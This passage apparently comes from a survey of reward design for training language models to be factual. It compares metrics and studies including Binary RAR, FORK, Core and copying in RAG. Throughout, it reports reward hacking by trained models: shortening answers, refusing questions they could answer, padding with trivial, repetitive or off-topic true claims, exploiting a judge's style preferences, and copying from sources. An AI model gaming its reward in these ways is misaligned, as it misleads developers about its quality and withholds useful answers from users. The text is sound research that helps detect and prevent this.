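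The choice of K also affects the incentive to write short answers. With K = 20, the ninth claim in the example becomes worth adding. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall stays at 1 and another claim helps only if it raises precision, so the model again has an incentive to stop. *Only Say What You Know* sets K to the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers in a domain. If many of those models wrote short answers, K would drop and short answers would get higher recall.

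*Beyond Precision* (2026) avoids a fixed K. It retrieves documents for each question, extracts a list of reference facts from them, and measures how many of those facts the answer covers.

Another option is to charge a fixed price per claim. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use the reward

Σ (*z* − ε)

where *z* is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is the price. They set ε to 0.6, so a right claim earns 0.4, a wrong one costs 0.6, and a claim is worth making only if its chance of being right is above 0.6. In the example, the best answer has the first five claims, and the sixth makes no difference. The bar does not depend on how good the rest of the answer is.

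*Only Say What You Know* derives the same kind of rule from first principles. If a right claim adds *u* to the score and a wrong one subtracts *v*, the model should state a claim when its chance of being right is at least *v* / (*u* + *v*). A threshold of 0.6 therefore treats a wrong claim as one and a half times as bad as a right claim is good. At a threshold of 0, the model gains by stating every claim that has any chance of being right. At a threshold of 1, right claims earn nothing, so the model does best by staying silent.

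Liu and Wang found that a penalty of 1.0 made their model conservative and reduced its recall, while 0.6 gave the best trade-off. Their full method, which also trains the model to estimate its confidence in each claim, raised the accuracy of a Llama 3.1 model's biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%. Recall stayed close to the original model's on a benchmark with reference claims. A fixed penalty only works this well if the model can distinguish its safer claims from its riskier ones.

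### Binary RAR

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a reward that gives no partial credit. This binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

For each training prompt, the researchers searched Google using a reference answer and stored up to ten web pages. During training, a retriever picks the eight passages from those pages that are most relevant to each new answer. The judge, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer with these passages and does not split it into claims, which makes scoring two to four times faster than VeriScore. Its instructions include the line "Omitting information is not a factual error." A false claim also passes if the retrieved passages do not contradict it.

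In theory, this reward favors short answers and refusals even more than precision does. In the ten-claim example, the expected reward (last column of the table) is 0.98 for one claim and 0.003 for all ten, while "I don't know" always gets the full reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the KL penalty and the base model's existing behavior to preserve correct answers.

The formula for the optimal policy shows why this could work. Under Binary RAR, the factor e^(*r*/β) is the same for every passing answer, so a detailed answer that passes keeps its original odds against a short one that passes. Binary RAR therefore favors brevity only because short answers pass more often. When the reward is precision, the factor differs even between two good answers. At β = 0.001, an answer with a precision of 0.95 gains a factor of e^50 over one with 0.90.

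The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with each reward. The first four rows of the table are error rates, so lower is better. WildHallucinations covers obscure people, places and other topics. PopQA has short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a model judge to score general helpfulness.

| Test | Base model | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
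|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, unsupported claims (%) | 76.2 | 51.7 | 45.8 |
| WildHallucinations, unsupported claims (%) | 47.6 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| PopQA, wrong answers (%) | 71.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| GPQA, wrong answers (%) | 50.0 | 41.1 | 28.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 |

Both rewards reduced errors, by almost the same amount on WildHallucinations. They differed much more in their effect on helpfulness. The VeriScore-trained model lost nearly a quarter of its AlpacaEval score and wrote more general, superficial text, which the next section discusses.

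The comparison has two weaknesses. The VeriScore reward appears to have been only the share of supported claims, without the terms for detail and relevance that *Learning to Reason for Factuality* adds. The researchers also stopped a run if it lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, so the models kept their general skills partly because of when training stopped. This rule did not protect the VeriScore run, which they ended after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000.

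Binary RAR also failed when the KL penalty was too weak. At β = 0.001, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers that avoided errors but lost on AlpacaEval. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The ablation was presumably on the 4B model, since the main 4B run used 0.003, while the main 8B run used 0.001 without collapsing.

This difference must come from the path that training took, because the optimal policy would almost completely eliminate failing answers at either β. It multiplies the odds of a passing answer over a failing one by e^1000 at the lower β and by e^333 at the higher one. A β that is safe for one model is weak evidence of what is safe for another.

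Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried three variants of the rewards, and all three hurt helpfulness:

- **VeriScore with a cutoff at 0.5.** This made the reward binary, but it remained sensitive to writing style.
- **The share of claims that the evidence does not contradict.** This avoided penalizing claims just because the search had missed them, but the model drifted toward true statements that were less relevant.
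- **A rating from 0 to 10 by the same judge.** The model exploited the judge's preference for certain styles.

The researchers conclude that the reward must be binary and cover the whole answer. The first variant shows that a binary reward alone is not enough.

*Only Say What You Know* later trained Qwen3-8B with Binary RAR in a different setup and found much smaller effects. Averaged over five benchmarks, precision rose from 60.2 to 62.7, recall fell from 79.4 to 76.2, and F1@K barely changed, from 65.6 to 65.8. On biographies, where Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a large improvement, precision fell by one point.

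### Telling selectivity from gaming

If a model's answers get shorter and their precision rises, the model may have learned to leave out wrong claims or just to say less. Counting right and wrong claims separately can distinguish the two.

After Binary RAR training, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. Randomly cutting the original biographies to 13.6 claims would have left about 4.0 correct ones. The trained model kept more than twice as many, so it selected its claims well. With K = 10, these averages give an F1@K of 0.44 before training and 0.73 after. Random cutting would have lowered F1@K to 0.34.

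After training, the model refused 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. These rates imply that right answers fell from about 20.4% of all questions to 18.0%, while wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. Only about 5% of the new refusals replaced right answers, whereas 22% would have if the model had refused at random.

On GPQA, the model refused 27.5% of questions. About 18% of the new refusals replaced right answers, compared with the 49% expected if it had refused at random. The refusals were still selective, but a user loses more right answers. When the researchers told the model to guess, it was as accurate as before on both tests, so it had not forgotten the answers.

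Whether a refusal is justified also depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. On PopQA, the model gave up about one right answer for every eighteen wrong ones it avoided, which almost any user would accept. On GPQA, it gave up roughly one for every five, and someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer that the model guess.

Refusing whole questions is a poor strategy for long answers, where the model usually knows something. In *Only Say What You Know*, a baseline that trained Qwen3-8B to abstain cut its F1@K from 65.6 to 30.2. The paper's own method labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable and trains the model to build its answer from the reliable steps. For Qwen3-14B, this made answers 61% shorter and raised precision from 62.7 to 72.5, while recall fell only from 79.9 to 78.8. That recall figure may miss some lost detail, because it doesn't count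 supported claims beyond K.

### Checking coverage with key points

Counting an answer's correct claims does not show whether they are the ones the question called for. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage with a rubric for each question. Two language models independently draft lists of required and optional key points, a third merges them, and a judge marks which points an answer covers.

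An answer that misses any required point scores 0.8 times the share of required points it covers. An answer that covers them all scores 0.8 plus 0.2 times the share of optional points it covers. For example, an answer with four of five required points scores 0.64 even if it includes every optional one, while an answer with all five required points and half the optional ones scores 0.90.

The researchers trained two models with GRPO, changing only the reward. Their support reward is 1 if every factual sentence in the answer is supported and 0 otherwise. In the table, "supported" is the share of answers that pass this test, and "claims" is the average number of factual sentences per answer.

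| Reward | Qwen3-4B: supported | Coverage | Claims | DeepSeek 8B: supported | Coverage | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Support, detail, relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Support, key points | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 |
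| Support, key points, relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 |
| Key points only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |

With the support reward alone, both models made fewer unsupported statements but covered less of what the questions asked for. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. Performance also fell on other tasks, with Qwen's win rate in creative writing dropping from 0.208 to 0.108.

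Much of the improvement in support may come from shorter answers, since the test requires every claim to be supported and a longer answer has more chances to fail. If errors are independent, the DeepSeek base model's figures imply that about 92% of its claims were supported. At that rate, cutting answers from 19.4 claims to 8.6 would raise the share of fully supported answers to about 0.50, close to the trained model's 0.512. For Qwen, the same calculation predicts an increase to 0.32, which is a little over half of the observed rise.

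With key points added to the reward, the DeepSeek model did almost as well on support while making an average of 17.3 claims. This implies that about 96% of its claims were supported, which looks like a real gain. These estimates are rough because they come from averages over four quite different benchmarks, including one on which almost no answers passed. But Wang and colleagues report that the share of supported claims changed much less during Qwen's training than the other two measures.

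Wang and colleagues' support reward closely resembles Binary RAR, yet it reduced coverage sharply. Binary RAR tolerates claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, while the support reward fails the whole answer if it contains one such claim. The models, prompts and training settings also differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

Wang and colleagues prefer a reward that weights support at 0.5, key points at 0.4 and relevance at 0.1. It was the only reward that improved both models on support and on tasks outside the training set. It still gives models a considerable incentive to leave out content rather than risk an unsupported sentence. An answer with no unsupported sentences and no key points scores at least 0.5, which is the most a complete answer with one unsupported sentence can score.

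### Rewards that favor length

Ordinary preference tuning pushes models toward longer answers. In 2024, Lin and colleagues had a Llama 2 model score its own answers for how well they followed instructions. Preference tuning on those scores made its biographies 22% longer. Correct facts rose from 21.1 to 24.6 per biography, but wrong ones rose from 26.8 to 35.0, so only about 30% of the net added facts were correct. FActScore fell from 44.7 to 42.3. A model judge still preferred the tuned model's answers to general instructions 73% of the time.

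The effect varied. On one set of factual questions, preference tuning added both correct and wrong facts but raised FActScore from 38.6 to 41.6. Tuning on factuality alone shortened only the biographies. It made answers to the factual questions 23% longer, raised correct facts from 16.7 to 17.5 and cut wrong ones from 29.0 to 19.0.

Lin and colleagues' full method combines both kinds of preference pairs and also changes the earlier fine-tuning. It produced 25.9 correct and 28.5 wrong facts per biography, better on both counts than ordinary preference tuning, and scored about the same on following instructions. For Marianne McAndrew, an obscure actress, the model with ordinary preference tuning wrote a detailed biography full of errors, while the model trained with the full method wrote a shorter one.

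Rubrics can cause a more extreme version of the same problem. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a reward equal to the weighted share of rubric items that an answer satisfied. Most items in such datasets are satisfied by including something and few by leaving something out, so adding text rarely lowers the reward.

After training, the model satisfied more of the rubric, but its answers were nearly four times as long. The share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. When a GPT-5.4 judge compared the answers without seeing the rubrics, it chose the trained model's answer over the original model's 3.1% of the time.

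Their alternative, FORK, adds a precision term, which is the share of roughly sentence-length units in the answer that are both correct and necessary. FORK measures necessity by giving each rubric item one credit, split equally among the units that address it. If three sentences make the same point about a drug's dosage, each gets a third of a credit, while a sentence that is the only one to address two items gets two credits. The training judge sets a threshold for each answer, and units below it count as unnecessary.

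The reward combines this precision *P* with the rubric score *R*:

(1 + *b*²) · *P* · *R* / (*b*² · *P* + *R*)

The constant *b* sets the balance between the two. Values above 1 give more weight to coverage.

| Reward | Rubric score (%) | Precision (%) | Average length | Win rate against base model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Rubric score only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 |
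| Rubric score plus two general items | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3 |
| FORK, *b* = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 |

The third row shows the result of adding two items to every rubric, one for necessary content and one for correct content. This barely helped, perhaps because two items carry little weight in a long list. FORK kept most of the gain in coverage, with answers less than half as long. With *b* = 1.25, its coverage matched that of the coverage-only reward at 35.8%, and its precision was still 49.0%.

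The results also depend on how the reward combines its two terms. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average of precision and rubric score instead, precision rose slightly to 55.3%, but the rubric score fell to 26.2%. A simple average lets high precision make up for missing content, which partly restores the incentive to write less. The formula above limits this because a low value on either term pulls the whole score down.

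The weakest part of FORK is its measure of necessity. On 40 answers, the training judge's direct verdicts on necessity correlated at only 0.53 with the majority verdict of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for correctness. The credit system seems to help, since removing the 40% of sentences it ranked least necessary hardly reduced the rubric score. But Ryu and colleagues tested this on answers from the base model, before any policy had trained against the measure.

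## Vague, trivial and off-topic true statements

A model can also raise its precision without writing less, by adding filler claims, which are true and supported but do not help answer the question. The VeriScore-trained model in the Binary RAR study drifted toward such claims as its text became more general and superficial. If 10 of an answer's 20 claims are right, its precision is 0.50. Adding 20 filler claims raises precision to 30 out of 40, or 0.75, although all ten errors remain.

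F1@K does not guard against vague, trivial or off-topic claims, because it counts supported claims regardless of their content. The best answer in the previous section's ten-claim example had an F1@10 of 0.648, while an answer containing only ten supported filler claims would get a perfect score of 1.

A model can produce filler by repeating a fact in other words, stating something trivially true, making a claim too vague to be wrong, or changing the subject.

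### Repetition and trivial facts

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, show how easily the first two work. They asked a language model for a biography of the footballer Adil Rami, and FActScore gave the result 81.5%. They then asked it to state something obviously true about Rami several times in different words. The model answered that Rami is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and plays in a football league. This answer scored 100%.

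Their remedy, Core, sits between the extraction of claims and the checking of them, and keeps only claims that are informative and do not overlap. It starts from a list of statements that are true of almost anyone or anything in the domain. For biographies, these might be that the subject is a person, breathes, exists and is famous. A small language model then estimates how likely each extracted claim *c* is, given each statement *h* on the list, and Core assigns the claim the weight

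*w*(*c*) = min over *h* of −log P(*c* | *h*)

A claim that is 90% likely given one of these statements has a weight of at most 0.11, while a claim that is only 1% likely given any of them has a weight of at least 4.6. Core discards a claim if it follows from a statement on the list.

Finally, Core chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another. For example, a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins might produce the claims that he was a pilot and that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969. The second implies the first, so Core keeps only the second. Core also requires a minimum share of the chosen claims to follow from the text they came from, because extractors sometimes add claims that the text does not make.

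The weights also keep a model from scoring well by listing every possibility. A model that does not know how a coin landed could claim both heads and tails, and would score 50% if the metric scored the two claims separately. Core instead selects the combined claim that the coin landed both ways, because that claim is so improbable, and the score drops to zero.

In another example, a text states that Rami is a professional football player, belongs to a football squad and plays center-forward. Only the last is false, since Rami is a defender. The extractor turns the text into nine claims, mostly variations on "plays football". Eight are supported, so precision is 89%. Core keeps four of the nine, three of them supported, which lowers precision to 75%. Some overlap remains, since the four include both "is a football player" and "is a member of a football squad".

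To test Core more widely, Jiang and colleagues wrote trivial and repetitive biographies of five people by hand. They used these as examples for Mistral 7B to generate many more, then fine-tuned Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 on the results. The fine-tuned models produced trivial or repetitive text in response to ordinary requests for a biography. The table shows the precision (%) of their biographies of people held out from training.

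| Writer and style | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 29.6 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2 | 0.68 | 70.3 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.35 | 36.0 | 4.37 |

Without Core, GPT-2's trivial biographies scored far higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat one. SAFE's relevance check did not help much, because trivial statements such as "Rami is a person" are still relevant to Rami.

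A second experiment added filler to biographies that contained errors. The researchers took the supported claims from ordinary biographies, changed about half of them to be false, and merged them into new biographies. FActScore fell from 54.0% to 47.7%. Appending six trivial sentences raised the score to 54.2%, slightly above the original, and appending ten raised it to 57.0%. With Core, the original biographies scored 49.6% and the corrupted ones 41.0%. Adding trivial or repetitive text never raised the corrupted biographies' score above 43.1%.

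Core is less effective against vagueness. Its weights determine which claims survive, but every surviving claim counts equally in the final precision. A biography that gives the correct century of birth instead of the date gets full credit for that claim, unless the text also contains a more specific claim that displaces it. Core also depends on its list of trivial statements, which a policy could learn to work around. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) instead removes sentences that a checker can accept when given only the question.

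Jiang and colleagues' models imitated examples, so these results show that FActScore rewards repetition, but not that reinforcement learning would produce it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that it can, based on a related experiment in which a model wrote critiques of answers and was rewarded for matching human critiques. When the reward was recall, the model wrote far too many critiques. After the researchers switched to an F1 score, the model began repeating identical critiques late in training, so they told the judge to check for repetition first.

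### Changing the subject

When Chen and colleagues trained a model for factuality and detail, it produced the wholly irrelevant statements that the debate over relevance in VeriScore and SAFE had treated as hypothetical. In an early experiment, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that Wildes is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and offered information on immigration law instead. It then gave many correct facts on that subject. The answer was detailed and precise, but only its first few words were about Wildes.

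Their reward therefore has three terms:

*F* / (*T* + 1) + λ · log(1 + *F*) + μ · *R*

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims, both counted by a faster version of VeriScore. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. *R* is 1 if a relevance judge prefers the answer to one from the base model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count (this λ is unrelated to the 1/β of earlier sections). An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

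The extra 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero, but it also changes the incentive. One perfect claim earns only 0.5, while ten perfect claims earn 0.91. Adding a claim with a chance *p* of being right raises the expected value of this term exactly when

*p* > *F* / (*T* + 1)

In the ten-claim example, the best answer under this term has four claims and an expected reward of 0.73, whereas the best answer under ordinary precision has only one claim. This may explain why the precision term alone increased the number of supported claims in Chen and colleagues' ablation, which removes or adds one term at a time, even though they write that optimizing for factuality alone made answers much shorter.

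The extra 1 can explain only part of this, because its effect fades as answers get longer, and at forty claims it lowers the score by 2%. The effect of filler is not limited in this way. If the model in the ten-claim example also knew twenty filler claims that were certainly true, its best answer would contain all twenty and only the safest of its ten real claims.

### The ablation

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, then trained it with GRPO. They averaged the results over six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's, so 50% means no change in helpfulness.

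| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
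| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Training with the precision reward alone improved every factuality figure in the table but lowered the answers' win rate as judged by GPT-4o. Adding the detail term improved precision and detail further and lowered the win rate again. When the researchers read these answers, they found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

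The claim counts support the same conclusion. Adding the detail term brought 8.3 more supported claims per answer and only 0.4 more unsupported ones, so about 95% of the net additional claims were supported, compared with about 75% of the claims from the model trained on precision alone. Extra claims that are supported so much more often than the rest are probably easy ones. Developers could look for this pattern in their own training runs without new labels.

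The detail term may not be the only cause, however. With λ at 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. The table also gives a single figure for each reward, with no spread across repeated runs, so some of the difference between these two rows could be due to chance.

Replacing the detail term with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%. The resulting model scores almost the same on factuality as the precision-only model, with 29.0 supported claims against 30.0 and 10.8 unsupported against 10.1. The metric therefore barely reflects the eleven-point gap in helpfulness between the two models.

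Preference tuning had a similar problem. In their DPO run, Chen and colleagues paired answers by precision and required their lengths to be within about 10% of each other, so that the model wouldn't learn to write less. This prevented short answers but didn't make the longer ones useful. Precision rose to 67.8% and supported claims to 25.7, but the win rate fell to 37.8%.

### Whether a relevance judge closes the gap

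The ablation shows that a relevance judge can help. During training, Llama 3.3 70B extracted and checked the claims, and the original Llama 3.1 8B model judged relevance. The evaluation instead used VeriScore's own fine-tuned extractor and checker, with GPT-4o judging helpfulness, so the gains are unlikely to come only from quirks of the training judges. But the training and evaluation versions of VeriScore count claims the same way, so both count a true but useless claim as a success. Chen and colleagues also say that their study lacks human validation because of the cost, and that training may have fitted the model to the quirks of their checking setup. A later section describes an independent reproduction of this reward that counts filler claims directly.

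The relevance term is fairly easy to satisfy. The judge writes its own answer to the question, then decides whether the policy's answer is better. Its instructions are to ignore length and not to verify facts. Once an answer wins this comparison, making it more relevant does not raise the reward, and adding filler does not lower it unless there is enough to make the answer lose.

The other reward terms can also outweigh the relevance term. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased supported claims from 32.8 to 44.2, which adds about 0.029 to the reward at the higher λ. The win rate fell by 6.1 points. If the training judge's verdicts changed as much as GPT-4o's, the relevance reward fell by only about 0.006, much less than the gain from the extra claims. Developers would therefore have to retune μ whenever they changed the other terms.

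Even the recommended model, trained with precision and relevance, has suspicious results on Factory-Hard, a set of questions chosen to be difficult for current models. Its precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, and its supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. DeepSeek-V3, which has more than eighty times as many parameters, had a precision of 22.3% and 10.9 supported claims per answer. Training on scores does not teach a small model many obscure facts, and the model could not search the web. Training may have brought out knowledge that the base model had but left out of its answers, but so many new supported claims most likely came from making easier statements. The win rate on these questions was only 47.1%.

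Judges that assess relevance sentence by sentence also have trouble. Ryu and colleagues tried a version of FORK without credits, in which the judge only decided whether each sentence was necessary. The model trained this way won 44.0% of comparisons with the base model, while the model trained with full FORK won 68.0%. A model rewarded only for a judge's overall preference won 65.4%, but it covered less of the rubric than the full FORK model.

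These win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the evaluation prompt with one from earlier work, the sentence-by-sentence version's win rate rose from 44.0% to 84.6%, overtaking the overall-preference reward, which rose from 65.4% to 80.8%. Another variant, which used precision criteria drafted for each question before training, rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. Neither prompt is obviously the right one. The eleven-point gap in Chen and colleagues' ablation came from a single evaluation prompt, and it would be more convincing if it also appeared under several others.

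Scoring answers against a list of facts fixed before training leaves the policy less room to earn reward by appealing to a judge's preferences. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* builds such a checklist by sampling eight answers to each question from the base model, keeping the claims that Wikipedia supports, and removing duplicates and unimportant items. One part of the reward is the share of the checklist that an answer covers correctly, and another is accuracy on the items it attempts. A separate truthfulness score averages a learned model's estimates of how likely each claim in the answer is to be true. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B on the LongFact and Factory benchmarks, with win rates measured against the base model.

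| Reward | LongFact: precision | F1@64 | Win rate (%) | Factory: F1@64 | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.685 | 0.637 | – | 0.262 | – |
| Truthfulness only | 0.793 | 0.685 | 36.8 | 0.296 | 15.3 |
| Checklist only | 0.672 | 0.695 | 95.0 | 0.248 | 81.5 |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.704 | 0.733 | 94.6 | 0.309 | 65.5 |

Training for truthfulness alone raised F1@64 on both benchmarks, but the trained model's answers lost most comparisons, including about 85% on Factory. Recall did not fall on either benchmark, so a drop in supported claims cannot explain the losses. Filler fits these results better than excessive caution does.

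The checklist prevented this collapse because filler that is not on the list earns no coverage, but filler still raises the average truthfulness score. The checklist can only contain facts that the base model already produced, so any other fact earns no coverage credit. The high win rates are less impressive because the opponent was a base model without chat training, prompted with ten examples.

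The same study gives some evidence for rewarding detail. After the model was first trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, training it using GRPO with a FActScore reward gave win rates of 29.6% on LongFact and 30.2% on Factory. Adding the number of claims to the reward raised these to 70.3% and 61.5%, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. This may be because a 14-billion-parameter model can supply more relevant facts than an 8-billion-parameter one. Rewarding detail is probably safe only while the model can still add useful information.

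### When vagueness is honest

Vague claims are harder to classify than repetition or a change of subject, because a model that is unsure of a date should say something vaguer. Suppose a model is 70% sure of someone's birth year and 95% sure of the decade. Stating the decade improves expected precision more than stating the year, and "was born at some point" is the safest claim. VeriScore might not extract such an empty statement, but the model would still have avoided the risk of a wrong date.

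A metric could instead credit each correct claim for how much it narrows the possibilities. If a reader knows only the century, and every year is equally likely, the correct year provides log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information and the correct decade 3.3 bits. For a model that is 70% sure of the year and 95% sure of the decade, the expected credit is 0.70 × 6.6 ≈ 4.7 bits for the year and 0.95 × 3.3 ≈ 3.2 bits for the decade, while "at some point" earns nothing. The model should therefore give the year rather than the decade if it is at least 47.5% sure of the year. That threshold is too lenient for readers who would be harmed by a wrong date, but subtracting 5 bits for each wrong claim raises it to about 68%. Core's weights have the right form for this kind of credit, though Core uses them only to select claims.

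Rewarding specificity without such a penalty would encourage guessing. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) criticizes earlier evaluations for telling human annotators or model judges to prefer more specific answers while overlooking the resulting loss of correctness. It proposes selective abstraction, which replaces uncertain details with more general statements. A threshold controls how readily it does so, and raising the threshold makes the answer more reliable but less detailed. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) similarly edits claims after GPT-5.4 has drafted an answer. It compares this approach with deleting uncertain claims or withholding the whole answer, using 11,705 claims from 2,280 LongFact prompts.

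Counting the facts in an answer does not measure how specific they are. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to meet a requested level of accuracy, using examples that leave out as little low-confidence content as possible. When asked for complete accuracy, the model produced answers containing only verified facts 23.6% of the time, while the baselines never did. But the study measures informativeness by the number of facts mentioned, so an exact date and a vague one count the same.

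In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the trained model's answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York contains both honest vagueness and filler. The base model stated that the emergency department has over 170,000 visits a year, a figure the researchers marked as invented, and gave a false founder and founding date. The trained model helped the reader by leaving out that figure and stating only that the department is one of the busiest in the city. It also corrected the founding date to 1736. But it repeated that date and the street address, and added that Bellevue "provides a range of services", which did not help the reader.

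A direct question can help separate the two kinds of vagueness. If a trained model writes that something happened "at some point" but reliably gives the right year when asked, its vague answer left out useful information that it had. If it gets the year wrong, the vagueness was justified. The Binary RAR paper reports a similar test for refusals, in which the model was told to guess. Chen and colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear how many of the unsupported claims that training removed were replaced by justified vagueness, and how many correct details were removed with them.

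## Copying from the source text

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they answer from documents supplied with the question, such as search results or a company's files. The usual metric for these systems is faithfulness, which is factual precision measured against the supplied documents alone. Developers now train models against this metric. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a judge that rewards a model for following instructions and making only claims that the supplied document supports.

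A model can score well on faithfulness by copying from its source, because a document nearly always supports its own sentences. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) tested this by using the top search result, word for word, as the answer. These answers scored 99.4 out of 100 on both measures of citation quality but only 35.1 on correctness.

Summarization researchers noticed the problem earlier. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) trained models to write headlines with different amounts of copying, and did nothing else to make them faithful. Human ratings of faithfulness rose from 72% for the model that copied least to 89% for the one that copied most. Two published methods for improving faithfulness scored slightly lower than these results would predict for the same amount of copying, so their gains probably came from copying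 more.

Human raters can reward copying too. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a summarizer on people's choices between summaries, with a KL penalty. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, and raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Checking a metric against these raters would not have revealed that it favored copying, because the raters favored it too.

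### How much the reward pays for copying

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues study this incentive in RAG. Their reward *R* is the share of an answer's sentences that the judge model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, labels as supported by the retrieved passages. They call a sentence "copied" if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more words that appear verbatim in the passages, and "authored" otherwise.

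Let *s*_c be the share of copied sentences that the judge accepts, *s*_a the share of authored sentences that it accepts, and ρ the share of the answer's sentences that are copied. The accepted sentences then make up ρ*s*_c + (1 − ρ)*s*_a of the answer, which rearranges to

*R* = *s*_a + ρ(*s*_c − *s*_a)

The reward can rise because the model's own sentences become more reliable, which raises *s*_a. Whenever *s*_c is larger than *s*_a, copying more also raises the reward by increasing ρ, even if the model's own sentences don't improve.

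On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, the judge rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. Replacing one self-written sentence with a copied one in a ten-sentence answer therefore adds about 0.011 to the expected reward. This difference is small, but it favors copying on nearly all of the roughly 3,700 training questions. On ELI5, where Reddit users ask for simple explanations, the gap between the two rejection rates is almost twice as large, at 21 points.

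Copied sentences are safer, as the judge's scores imply. Human annotators marked errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, across 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers. Copying is therefore mainly a case of an omitted quality, and a more accurate judge would still reward it. (Judges are also more likely to accept authored sentences whose wording is close to the source, a bias that a later section covers.) Copying increases even without training. When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of eight base-model answers, copying rose for every model and every set of questions.

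### What training did

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise *R*. They prompted the model to answer "in your own words", but the reward included no check that it did.

The table shows results on ASQA. Copy share is the percentage of an answer's words that lie in exact five-word matches with the source text. A vacuous sentence is one that the judge accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" for a question about a song. The table gives vacuous sentences as a percentage of supported authored sentences. Exact match is the percentage of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the model's text.

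| Training | Reward | Exact match | Copy share | Words | Refusals (%) | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 87.1 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 98.9 | 27.6 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
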